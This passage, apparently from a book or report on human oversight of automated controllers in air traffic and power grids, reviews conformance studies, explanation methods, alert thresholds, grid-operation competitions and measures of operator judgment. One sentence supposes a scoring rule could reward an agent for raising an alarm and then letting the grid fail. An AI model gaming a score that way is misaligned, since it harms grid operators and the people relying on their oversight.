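The cleanest evidence for conformance comes from MUFASA, a European air traffic project that used no solving algorithm. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 experienced air traffic controllers each solved the same disguised conflict four times. In a later simulation, they received either their own earlier solution or a colleague's contrasting one as advice, without knowing its source. They accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. The colleagues' solutions were also workable and safe, so bad advice is unlikely to explain the difference.

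TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that participants rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%. Even a controller that copied an operator perfectly might therefore have nearly a quarter of its advice rejected.

One possible reason is that people don't always solve a conflict the same way. Someone who chooses one solution 86% of the time and another 14% will match a randomly chosen earlier solution of their own only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). This inconsistency is probably only part of the answer. It would account for the whole rejection rate if people rejected everything they would not have done themselves at that moment, but they accepted many of their colleagues' solutions.

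The follow-up by Westin and colleagues examined how consistent people are. Fourteen air traffic controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved a conflict between two aircraft on perpendicular tracks four times. Seven consistently steered one aircraft behind the other, four consistently steered one in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. If a designer copies "turn aircraft A right" from a controller whose habit is "go behind", the resulting advice will seem foreign to that controller.

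The follow-up found a weaker benefit from conformance. The trainees accepted 77.8% of the advice that resembled their own solutions and 66.7% of the rest. The difference, two advisories out of 18, was not significant. The five experienced participants accepted 19 of 20 advisories of either kind, and some participants said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The experienced group also rated advice as slightly safer and more like their own when the researchers said it came from a person, although the solutions were identical. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that people may judge how familiar a solution is partly by its source.

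### The MAHALO trials

A later European project called MAHALO tested conformance and explanation together in trials with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin and colleagues analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after finding errors in the other two data sets. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, facing each of six scenarios six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading when it found a conflict.

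The researchers crossed three levels of conformance with three of transparency. The advice was based on the participant's own habits, based on those typical of the group, or optimised without regard to anyone's habits. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a text explanation giving the target separation distance. Each participant completed all nine combinations in two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs.

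Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Conformance did, but the preferred kind of advice changed from one scenario to another:

| Trial and scenario | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings | Average gap between proposed and final separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
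| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | No significant overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised | Significantly largest for optimised |

In the second Italian scenario, more transparent displays increased agreement with the group advice but reduced agreement with the personal and optimised advice.

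#### Disagreement over separation distance

Westin and colleagues think the clearer displays lowered agreement by revealing a real difference of opinion. The extra information was mainly about separation distance. An air traffic controller who usually keeps aircraft 6 miles apart may accept a heading line without realising that it will put them 10 miles apart, but the text makes this obvious.

To examine this, the researchers split participants by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target. With the fullest display in the second Italian scenario, the closer group typically kept the proposed separation, while the other group changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. In the second Swedish scenario, the median change was 1.05 miles for the closer group and 3.24 miles for the other. The closer group also tended to agree with the advice more and rate it as easier to understand.

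This explanation is plausible, but the researchers split people into groups only after noticing a pattern in their separation distances. They made 84 comparisons between the groups, covering seven measures in four scenarios with three displays. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about four. One of the 11 went the other way: in the first Italian scenario with the plainest display, people whose habits were further from the optimised advice agreed with it more. With the fullest display, they agreed with it less than the other group, though not significantly. One would expect this reversal if the plain display had hidden the disagreement.

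#### Weaknesses of the personal advice

The researchers had only six solutions per scenario to build each person's advice from. Most participants had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the two, so there was often no clear habit to copy. In the first Italian scenario, participants with the plainest display rated the personal advice as significantly less like their own solution than the optimised advice. The optimised advice did better there, but because it also felt more familiar, the result doesn't show that people prefer optimised advice to their own habits, and may even be evidence for conformance.

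The advice could not reproduce some air traffic controllers' habits. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, CORDIS's summary of the project, reports that every advisory solved the conflict with one instruction to one aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Four of the 14 participants in the MUFASA follow-up did this. The summary also warns that such advice may steer people towards a particular kind of solution, and that comparing it with their own plan adds work.

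The label "optimised" also overstates the quality of the advice, which in Sweden aimed for more than twice the required separation of 5 miles. The algorithm tried to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short, but none of the trial's seven measures showed whether traffic flowed better as a result. MAHALO therefore could not test explanations where they should be most useful, when the software's solution is clearly better than the operator's habit.

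### Explanations in other air traffic trials

Two other European projects found little demand for explanations during live work. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes one of them, ARTIMATION, in which 21 experienced and student air traffic controllers saw solutions to conflicts between aircraft in three forms. A plain display showed the new routes and the instructions to give. A heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet another. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest safe moment to act. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate routes, not from a learned controller.

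Participants rated two statements about understanding from 1 to 5:

| Statement and difficulty | Plain display | Heat map | Storyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
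| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solutions harder to read and did not make people feel they knew the reasons any better. All the experienced participants preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

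The experts objected partly to the solutions themselves. The algorithm tended to move as few aircraft as possible, while the experts often spread the changes so that no single flight took the whole delay. Neither the heat map nor the storyboard was designed to explain why the algorithm favored moving fewer aircraft over spreading the delay. Students, by contrast, often doubted their own plan when the advice did not match it.

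The TAPAS project used a reinforcement learning agent trained on Spanish air traffic. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that air traffic controllers saw a table describing each conflict and a ranked list of instructions. The controllers tended to accept instructions that solved the conflict, even when they would have done something else. Most said that more information would not have improved their understanding in the time available. However, the conflict tool had no separate component for explaining the policy's choices, so the controllers were judging explanations they had not seen.

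The project also tested a planning tool that delays flights to prevent overcrowded sectors the next day. This tool did explain its choices, using a decision tree that imitated the policy. The planners found the tool useful but some of its explanations obscure, and wanted to see how a solution would affect each sector instead. They pointed out that they already trust an existing algorithm for allocating delays because it works, even though it is a black box to them.

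Participants in both projects saw more use for explanations in training. This fits the limits on study time, but the evidence comes mainly from questionnaires and interviews, which record what people think of an explanation, not whether they learned from it.

### Four kinds of explanation

The displays in ARTIMATION and MAHALO explained the traffic problem or the solution more than how a learned policy worked. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. Four kinds of method are especially relevant to operators.

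#### Reward breakdowns

A reward breakdown estimates a separate Q for each part of the reward. For the overloaded line, where switching carries a 10% risk of a 100-point loss, the breakdown would be:

| Action | Operating cost | Risk of losing the line | Total Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching | −2 | −9.5 | −11.5 |
| Redispatching | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The dispatcher can see that the controller accepts 9.5 points of risk to save 18 points of operating cost. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation when operator and controller disagree about priorities. It only works if designers built the reward from parts that dispatchers understand. Even then, the estimate for each part can be as wrong as the estimate of the total.

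#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows what would have to change for the controller to choose differently. Switching and redispatching are equally good when 2 + 0.95 × p × 100 = 20, where p is the risk of losing the line, so the controller would redispatch if p were above about 19%. A dispatcher who believes the risk is 25% then knows that the disagreement is about this risk and can check the estimate.

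There are usually many possible counterfactuals. A different wind forecast or a lower fuel price might also change the decision, so the software has to select which to show. It also has to exclude combinations of readings that could never occur on a real grid. Saulières notes that researchers have given counterfactuals relatively little attention in reinforcement learning.

#### Feature importance

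Feature importance ranks the controller's inputs by their effect on its decision. One common version, a saliency map, measures how much the highest Q changes when an input s changes slightly:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies this to a simulated aircraft that crosses a 40-mile square and must avoid a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the controller can turn the aircraft 5° left or right or keep it straight. A bar chart shows the saliency of the aircraft's position, heading and distance from the target, and of the zone's position. The zone's coordinates were most salient when the aircraft was near it, and the distance from the target was most salient near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift of priority from safety to efficiency.

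The charts are weaker evidence than they look. In the chapter's environment, the zone always has the same centre, so training included no examples of a zone somewhere else. A large gradient for the zone's coordinates therefore cannot show that the network learned how to respond to one. The size of a gradient also depends on the input's units, so a gradient per mile is not comparable with a gradient per degree. The demonstration involved a single aircraft, with no other traffic and no air traffic controllers.

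#### Policy summaries

A policy summary shows how the controller behaves in a small selection of situations. Software might replay the ten moments from the past month when the choice of action made the most difference, or a trainer might use a distilled decision tree. Summaries suit training, where they can correct a dispatcher's general picture of the controller. They are less useful for a decision the dispatcher has to make now, because the present case may not resemble any of the replayed moments.

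### Testing whether people learn from explanations

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four methods of explaining a controller's decisions by asking people to identify its goal. They trained controllers to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding each for one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online saw explanations of the controllers' decisions and chose which goal each controller had been trained for. Each person answered four questions per method, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

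| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the controller in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did better than chance on all four goals only when they saw the video. With the reward forecast, they did so mainly for the controller that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People apparently assumed that the controller looked at what a person with that goal would look at.

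The participants could not tell which explanations had helped them. They rated their understanding almost the same for the video and for the description of the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They were confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. This is a good reason to be careful with the ratings from the air traffic trials, because how much experts like an explanation may not reflect how much they learn from it.

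The study is limited because its participants were not operators and some found the instructions confusing. Air traffic controllers know their traffic much better than a volunteer knows a Pacman agent, but that knowledge might also make it easier for them to read their own reasons into a saliency map.

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone repair a faulty controller. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which non-experts examined a controller for the game Space Invaders whose input did not show its own ship. With counterfactual images, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

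Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that would compare several methods in this way, though they have not yet run it. They plan to put known faults into controllers for tasks such as cooling a data centre or running traffic lights. One fault is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. An AI coding agent would then try to repair each controller, using one explanation method at a time, with at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method. The score compares performance P before and after the repair with that of a sound controller:

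repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

If the broken controller earns 40 points, the repaired one 85 and a sound one 100, the repair has recovered 45 of the 60 lost points and scores 0.75. If the coding agent scores 0.5 without any explanation, the explanation method gets credit for only the remaining 0.25. The researchers expect at least one method to do worse than no explanation for some fault, because it will draw the agent's attention to a real symptom instead of the cause. The benchmark could help engineers choose debugging tools, but it is a poor test of how well an explanation would help a dispatcher who has six minutes to act and, unlike the coding agent, can't read the controller's source code.

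### When to conform and when to explain

The value of departing from an operator's habit depends on how much better the new solution is and on whether the operator can tell good departures from bad ones. Suppose that a share q of the controller's departures are improvements, each worth g points more than the habit, and that the rest are each worth l points less. The operator accepts a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, and otherwise follows the habit. Studying the explanation costs k points of time and attention. On average, a departure then gains

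q × a × g − (1 − q) × b × l − k

If several solutions are equally good, g is zero and departing from the operator's habits can only make the outcome worse. This is often the case when two aircraft have plenty of room around them and can safely pass in front of or behind each other. The software may as well propose what the air traffic controller would have done.

If a dispatcher always redispatches when switching would be better, g is 8.5 points in the example of the overloaded line. Suppose that the controller is right about this 90% of the time, accepting a wrong proposal loses 50 points, and studying the explanation takes off 2. If the explanation persuades the dispatcher 60% of the time whether or not the controller is right, the average result is 4.59 − 3 − 2, a loss of about 0.4 points. If it persuades them to accept 60% of the good proposals but only 20% of the bad ones, the average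 result is a gain of about 1.6 points. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the controller is right or wrong can therefore be worse than no explanation. CORDIS similarly argues, in discussing MAHALO, that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice.

The time available affects k, and therefore whether the agent should follow operators' habits or explain a departure. Hurter and colleagues gave participants 30 to 60 seconds to look at each display, a large part of the roughly three minutes an air traffic controller may have for the whole decision. If there is no time to explain a valuable departure, the agent can propose a familiar solution and suggest the improvement when there is more time, unless operators have already seen the departure in training.

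The two approaches can also be combined. The agent can first find all the solutions that are nearly as good as the best one, then propose the one most familiar to the operator. It departs from the operator's habit, and explains why, only when the habitual solution is not among them. Westin and colleagues suggest something close to this after MAHALO: air traffic controllers would set their preferred separation, and the system would optimise the rest of the solution. With such a setting, the system does not have to infer a habit from six examples.

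Matching each individual has a drawback in a team. The MUFASA follow-up points out that an air traffic controller who takes over a sector has to understand what the previous controller was doing and why. If the software had adapted to the previous controller, its half-finished plans may look strange to the next one. Software that follows a procedure shared by the whole team is safer in this situation, even if it suits each person a little less well.

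### When the habit is a mistake

A controller that copies an operator also copies the operator's errors. Westin and colleagues acknowledge this in the MUFASA follow-up, noting that conformance does not indicate how good a decision is.

Copying also removes an independent check. Suppose an air traffic controller chooses an unsafe solution in one conflict out of 50, and a separately trained agent does so in one out of 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one conflict out of 1,000. An agent that copies the air traffic controller perfectly is wrong less often than the separately trained one, but both it and the person are wrong in the same one conflict out of 50, and its agreement appears to confirm the mistake. In practice, the separately trained agent's errors will be partly related to the person's, because some conflicts are hard for everyone, but it could still be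 the better safeguard despite being less accurate.

Designers can reduce the danger by limiting what the controller may copy. Required separation and line ratings should come from engineering rules, and the controller should follow operators' habits only within those limits. It also helps to remove decisions that ended badly from the training data, but this leaves in mistakes that turned out well by luck. To find those, someone has to simulate what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

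Conformance can also make people trust software more than it deserves. Westin's thesis warns that a familiar style can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well a system performs, and treats this as an ethical problem for designers. The MUFASA follow-up nevertheless suggests using the effect to introduce new software, which would match the operator's style closely at first and depart from it more often as trust grew, gradually becoming a trainer.

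Westin and colleagues present this as a hypothetical strategy. Its weakness is that operators would form their trust and their mental model while the software's advice matched what they would have done, and would then apply both after the advice had changed. If designers use this strategy, they should announce each change beforehand and let operators see the first departures in a simulator, where they have time to question them and a wrong one does no harm.

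## Deciding when the controller should alert the operator

A controller that runs a grid for hours without help has to choose the few moments that justify interrupting the dispatcher. If it sends too few alerts, the dispatcher hears of a problem too late to study it, but a dispatcher who gets too many will start to ignore them, or will be busy with a needless one when a real emergency begins.

An alert is worth sending when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the attention it takes:

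p × h × L > c

The controller should alert the operator when phL > c, where p is the probability that the controller will fail without help, h is the probability that an alerted operator will prevent the failure, L is the harm the failure would do, and c is the harm done by diverting the operator's attention. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure does 100 units of harm, the operator could prevent it half the time, and an interruption does 2 units of harm. An alert is then worthwhile if p exceeds 4%. Once it is too late for the operator to prevent the failure, h is zero and an alert would only distract them.

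The dispatcher's attention is also limited. Suppose this alert would leave the dispatcher unable to deal with another one today, and there is a 10% chance of a second emergency in which an alert would be worth 40 points. The expected penalty for alerting now is then 6 points instead of 2, and the threshold for p rises from 4% to 12%.

### Estimating confidence

Many policies give each action a probability, which reflects only how strongly training favoured that action over the alternatives. A 95% probability for switching therefore doesn't mean that switching has a 95% chance of working. If every remedy is bad, the least bad one can still get 95%.

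Engineers can get a better signal by training several networks separately and comparing their estimates. Five networks that put the Q of switching at −10, −11, −11, −12 and −12 agree closely, but if they put it at −5, −12, −20, −40 and −90, at least some of them are badly wrong, which is a reason for the controller to alert the operator. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, use this spread to look for complicated situations. But networks trained in the same simulator can share its errors. If the simulator leaves out a protection device that trips a line early, all five may agree that the line is safe.

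A controller can also simulate its proposed action and send an alert if an overload remains. This tests the action itself, but the result depends on forecasts of demand, wind and outages, and the simulator may repeat its earlier errors.

The harm L must be estimated separately. In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) use criticality, the reward a controller would lose by acting at random for the next few steps. They simulate the controller from the present moment, repeat the simulation several times with random actions at the start, and average the loss in reward. This is too slow during operation, so the controller calculates a rough substitute, the gap between the reward it expects and the reward after the worst single action. For the overloaded line in the earlier example, these rewards are −11.5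 and about −90. A table prepared in advance converts the gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions the controller could take before the loss is likely to pass a limit set by the user.

In the Atari game Beamrider, a person who checked only the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins could prevent 47% of the agent's losses. However, criticality measures how much a mistake would matter, not how likely it is. A surgical robot working beside an artery is always in a critical situation, so alerts based on criticality alone would never stop, even if the controller were very reliable there. The quick substitute for criticality also comes from the controller's own estimates, so a controller that misjudges a danger may misjudge its criticality too.

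### The 2021 competition

The French grid operator RTE runs a series of competitions called "Learning to run a power network", in which teams submit software agents that operate a simulated grid. Agents improved from one edition to the next but still failed too often to run a grid alone. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, concludes that RTE should aim for an assistant that communicates with operators and leaves them in control.

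The 2021 edition therefore also scored warnings, as Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. A number called the attention budget stood in for a human operator, and nobody responded to the alarms.

Each agent operated a grid of 36 substations in 24 week-long scenarios with five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent could raise an alarm at any step and name which of three areas it expected to fail. Operating cost made up 70% of the final score and alarms 30%.

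#### The attention budget

Every alarm takes 1 unit from the budget. Otherwise the budget grows by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, and an agent with less than 1 unit cannot raise an alarm. A day has 288 steps, so

budget after an alarm = budget − 1

budget after any other step = min(3, budget + 1.5/288)

One unit of the budget takes 192 steps, or 16 hours, to return, so an agent that used up a full budget at 8 in the morning could not raise another alarm until midnight.

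The designers chose these values without measuring them on dispatchers. They are stricter than the alarm standard behind Johnsen and Park's guideline, under which an operator can handle six alarms an hour. But a dispatcher also gets alarms from other systems, and each alarm in the competition requires a full study of the grid.

#### The scoring rule

The ideal alarm comes 35 minutes before the grid fails, which is seven steps. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an alarm in the last 10 minutes leaves too little time for a study, and that one more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. If d is the number of steps between the alarm and the ideal time, a valid alarm scores

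100 × [1 − (d/5)²] × F

where F is 1 for the right area and two thirds for a wrong one. If an agent raises several valid alarms, only the best counts. An agent that gets through the whole week scores 100, and one that fails without a valid alarm scores −200.

The paper gives a linear rule, using d/5, but its published scores fit a rule using (d/5)². For example, an alarm 40 minutes ahead scored 64, two thirds of 96, whereas the linear rule would give about 53. The alarm reward in Grid2Op, the simulator used for the competition, follows the same squared curve but halves the score for a wrong area.

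#### The results

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each failed 8 of the 24 scenarios, 7 of them the same:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than 1 unit left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score on the leaderboard | 51.9 | 31.2 |

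An agent that completed 16 scenarios and never raised an alarm would have scored 16 × 100 − 8 × 200 = 0, so the alarms were useful by the competition's measure.

The agents were much better at predicting when the grid would fail than where. Only one of the nine valid alarms got the full score for its area, whereas picking one of the three areas at random should have succeeded about three times. Some agents may have named several areas at once, which also loses the bonus in Grid2Op's alarm reward.

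In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent's best alarm came exactly 10 minutes ahead of the failure, where the curve reaches zero and the −200 penalty applies. The same alarm one step earlier would have scored at least 24. These late alarms usually came just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line, which the agents could not foresee.

In the seventh, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then ran out of budget. In the same scenario, Xd_silly raised one alarm early in the week, compared with SupremaciaChina's two. It kept the grid running until almost the end of the week and still had budget for a valid alarm 20 minutes before the grid failed. On average, both agents raised far fewer alarms than the 1.5 a day their budget allowed, but they raised them in clusters during a crisis.

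The difference probably comes from how each agent decided when to raise an alarm. Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if no sequence would relieve the overload. SupremaciaChina responded to overloads and disconnected lines using rules and a trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be.

Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents ran out of budget after an alarm that happened to come at about the right time. Marot and colleagues think the agents would otherwise have raised more alarms, and conclude that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

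#### What the score leaves out

A needless alarm lowers the score only if it leaves too little budget for a later one. An agent that completes the week scores 100 even if it raised ten needless alarms, so the score does not reflect how often a dispatcher would have had to stop work to respond to them.

The score could also reward an agent for raising an alarm and then letting the grid fail 35 minutes later. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the failed scenarios and found no sign of it.

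Most importantly, the competition tested whether agents could predict their own failures, but it did not test whether warnings help operators prevent them. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, the competition measured something close to p, assumed a value for c and left h unknown.

### Why simple rules worked better with a passive agent

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on 24 scenarios. They paired each rule with an agent that did nothing and with a capable one that simulated many actions and chose the best. Neither agent completed any scenario, so there were always 24 failures to predict:

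| Alarm rule | Passive agent | Capable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 predicted | 10 of 24 predicted |
| The same, or a simulation shows that losing one more line would cause a serious overload | 21 of 24 predicted | 13 of 24 predicted |

The rules depend only on the state of the grid. This is nearly enough when the agent is passive, because an overload that nobody relieves usually ends in a blackout. A capable agent relieves many overloads, so the rules raise alarms about problems the agent is about to solve, and the alarm budget may be used up by the time the agent meets a problem it can't solve.

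Suppose a grid has 20 overloads, and a passive agent fails after 18 of them while a capable agent fails after 2. A rule that alerts the operator at every overload would be right 90% of the time with the passive agent but only 10% with the capable one. The capable agent's remaining failures are also the hard ones, such as a sudden collapse after the loss of a line, which a simple check of line loads is least likely to detect.

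An alarm rule that works for one controller may become a nuisance after engineers improve that controller. The rule has to predict what the controller can handle, and Marot and colleagues suggest learning the rule from data. The competition gives this idea only modest support, because SupremaciaChina's trained alarm model added a few points in validation tests.

### What later competitions changed

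The 2023 competition used a grid of 118 substations and changed what agents had to warn about. According to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by a company that competed, agents had to raise an alert when they might not be able to handle a line failure in the next hour. This removes a problem with the 2021 design, in which an agent could miss a failure just because it could not foresee the opponent's next move. A warning that the agent may not be able to handle the loss of a particular line may also be more useful to a dispatcher than a warning that the grid may fail in 35 minutes, because it gives the dispatcher a specific event to prepare for.

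Grid2Op provides a reward for training agents to do this. It has no attention budget and penalises needless alerts directly. These are the default values when the opponent disconnects a line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent had raised an alert for that line | −1 | +2 |
| Agent had not | +1 | −10 |

If p is the probability of a blackout after the line fails, the average reward is 2p − (1 − p) for an alert and (1 − p) − 10p for silence. The alert is better when p is above one in seven, or about 14%. Designers can adjust this threshold to suit how busy the dispatchers are by changing the four reward values. But the reward doesn't count alerts about lines that the opponent does not attack, although a real dispatcher would have to read those too.

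Artelys reports these scores for the top three entries:

| | Operation | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artelys | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| Second entry | 61.9 | 49.0 |
| Third entry | 59.4 | 46.6 |

The second entry ran the grid slightly better than Artelys but was much worse at predicting its own failures, so a good operating score is not enough to show that an agent's alerts are reliable.

A contestant's later article, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, compares ways of coordinating decisions across the grid's three zones. The alert score was 35.1 when the zones acted independently and 44.6 when they acted in sequence. The operating score differed by less than 3 points. One possible reason is that an agent can't judge whether the whole grid will cope with a failure if it ignores what the other zones will do.

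The example agent in Grid2Op (2023) simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack and raises alerts for the worst cases. This method has the same weakness as the 2021 rules if it measures only the strain on the grid and not the controller's ability to relieve it.

The scores from 2023 also come only from simulation. Artelys thinks the interface with operators is probably the most important problem to solve before such agents can be used in control rooms.

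### A recommendation, a set of options or a summary

An alert tells the dispatcher that something may go wrong, but the dispatcher still has to decide what to do. The designers can support that decision in three ways, which suit different moments:

| Form of communication | When the operator uses it | Main weakness | Evidence from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One recommendation | During the emergency | Easy to approve without checking | Simulations with air traffic controllers |
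| Several options, with evidence for and against each | Hours or a day ahead | Takes time to compare | Use in a Dutch control room |
| Summary of the controller's behaviour | In training | Omits situations that are not in the recordings | 160 people and a simulated car |

#### One recommendation

A single recommendation is the quickest to read, but the controller raises an alarm when it has little confidence in its own action, so the dispatcher would receive the recommendation just when it is least reliable. Showing which actions the controller simulated, and which line stayed overloaded in each simulation, would help the dispatcher look for a remedy outside the controller's list, such as phoning a neighbouring grid operator.

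In the air traffic trials, professionals often accepted a single piece of advice, sometimes even when they disagreed with it. Those were simulations, and the advice did not come with a warning that the software was unsure.

Evidence from live control rooms mostly shows whether tools exist. The British grid operator NESO found in a review that tools for choosing switching actions were partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but it judged the technology to be at an early stage. This count does not show whether dispatchers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

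#### Several options

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions, TenneT's planning tool, the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It searches for several options that are good in different ways, instead of a single best answer. One might relieve the most congestion, while another needs fewer switching actions. Operators can then use knowledge the software lacks. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool.

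The main disadvantage is the time it takes. If a dispatcher needs a minute and a half to check each option, four options take six minutes, which is all the study time available in the earlier example. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that GridOptions recommends actions for later the same day or the next day, so it avoids this problem. It doesn't have to interrupt anyone, so its use at TenneT provides no evidence about alarms.

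This is still the strongest operational evidence for any of the three forms, because real operators have the tool in their control room. Viebahn (2025) documents an evaluation of their experience with it. Such evaluations are a good way to learn whether people can and want to use a tool. To learn whether seeing the evidence for and against each option improves operators' decisions, TenneT would also need to compare those decisions with ones made from a single recommendation.

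#### Summaries that help people decide when to take over

Alarms depend on the controller recognising its own weakness. Menkes and colleagues studied how to help a person recognise it instead. In their model, a person watches a controller and can take over for a fixed number of steps at a cost c. Taking over is worthwhile if

expected reward with the person in control − c > expected reward with the controller in control

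The person usually knows too little about the controller to estimate the right-hand side, so Menkes and colleagues show them a few recorded episodes beforehand. To test a candidate set of episodes, they train a simple model on it to imitate the controller, then measure how well the model predicts the controller's actions in other episodes. If it predicts them well, the set should also help a person learn how the controller behaves. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the researchers search with a genetic algorithm.

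One experiment used a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over. Those who had watched the high-scoring set made significantly better choices (p = 0.02) and more often recognised that the car needed help in the left lane.

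A dispatcher could use a summary in the same way, for example to learn that a controller does badly when two northern lines are out of service. The dispatcher would then know to watch it closely in that situation even if it raised no alarm. Watching it could catch errors the controller makes with high confidence, which an alarm based on confidence will miss. But the summary can only reveal flaws that appear in the recordings, and a summary drawn from simulation will omit any conditions the simulator doesn't model.

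The study's task was also easier than working in a control room. The fault was confined to one lane, the scenes were paused, and participants only had to say when they would take over. In an earlier pilot, participants who saw a collision in a controller's summary tended to match that controller with other collision scenes, regardless of its speed or lane changes. A dispatcher who sees one blackout in a summary might likewise remember the blackout and miss the pattern that led to it.

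## Testing whether each side understands the other

A dispatcher who has studied a summary of a controller's behaviour may feel sure of when to take over. To find out whether that confidence is justified, testers need situations where they already know whether the controller is right. In a full test, they would first choose those situations, then check the operator's predictions about the controller and the controller's predictions about the operator, compare the two working together with each working alone, and repeat the exercise under time pressure. No published trial with operators appears to have covered all these steps.

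### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose a controller handles 100 cases and makes a mistake in 10 of them. Operator A takes over in 8 of those 10 cases and in 9 of the other 90. Operator B does not understand the controller at all and takes over in 17 cases at random:

| | Operator A | Operator B (on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeovers when the controller is wrong (10 cases) | 8 | 1.7 |
| Takeovers when the controller is right (90 cases) | 9 | 15.3 |
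| Share of the controller's actions accepted | 83% | 83% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 17% |

Operators A and B have the same acceptance rate, although A catches nearly five times as many errors. The hit rate is the share of the controller's errors in which the operator takes over, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for its correct actions. B's two rates are equal because B's takeovers are unrelated to whether the controller is wrong.

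Psychologists combine the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells errors from correct actions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and B's is 0. Another operator, C, catches 9 of the 10 errors but also takes over in 18 of the other 90 cases. C accepts only 73% of the controller's actions, yet C's d′ is also 2.12. C knows as much about the controller as A but steps in more readily, so a trainer who wanted fewer needless takeovers should work on C's threshold rather than C's mental model.

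Ratings are no better, since people in the Ms. Pacman study were often confident in wrong answers.

### Choosing the situations

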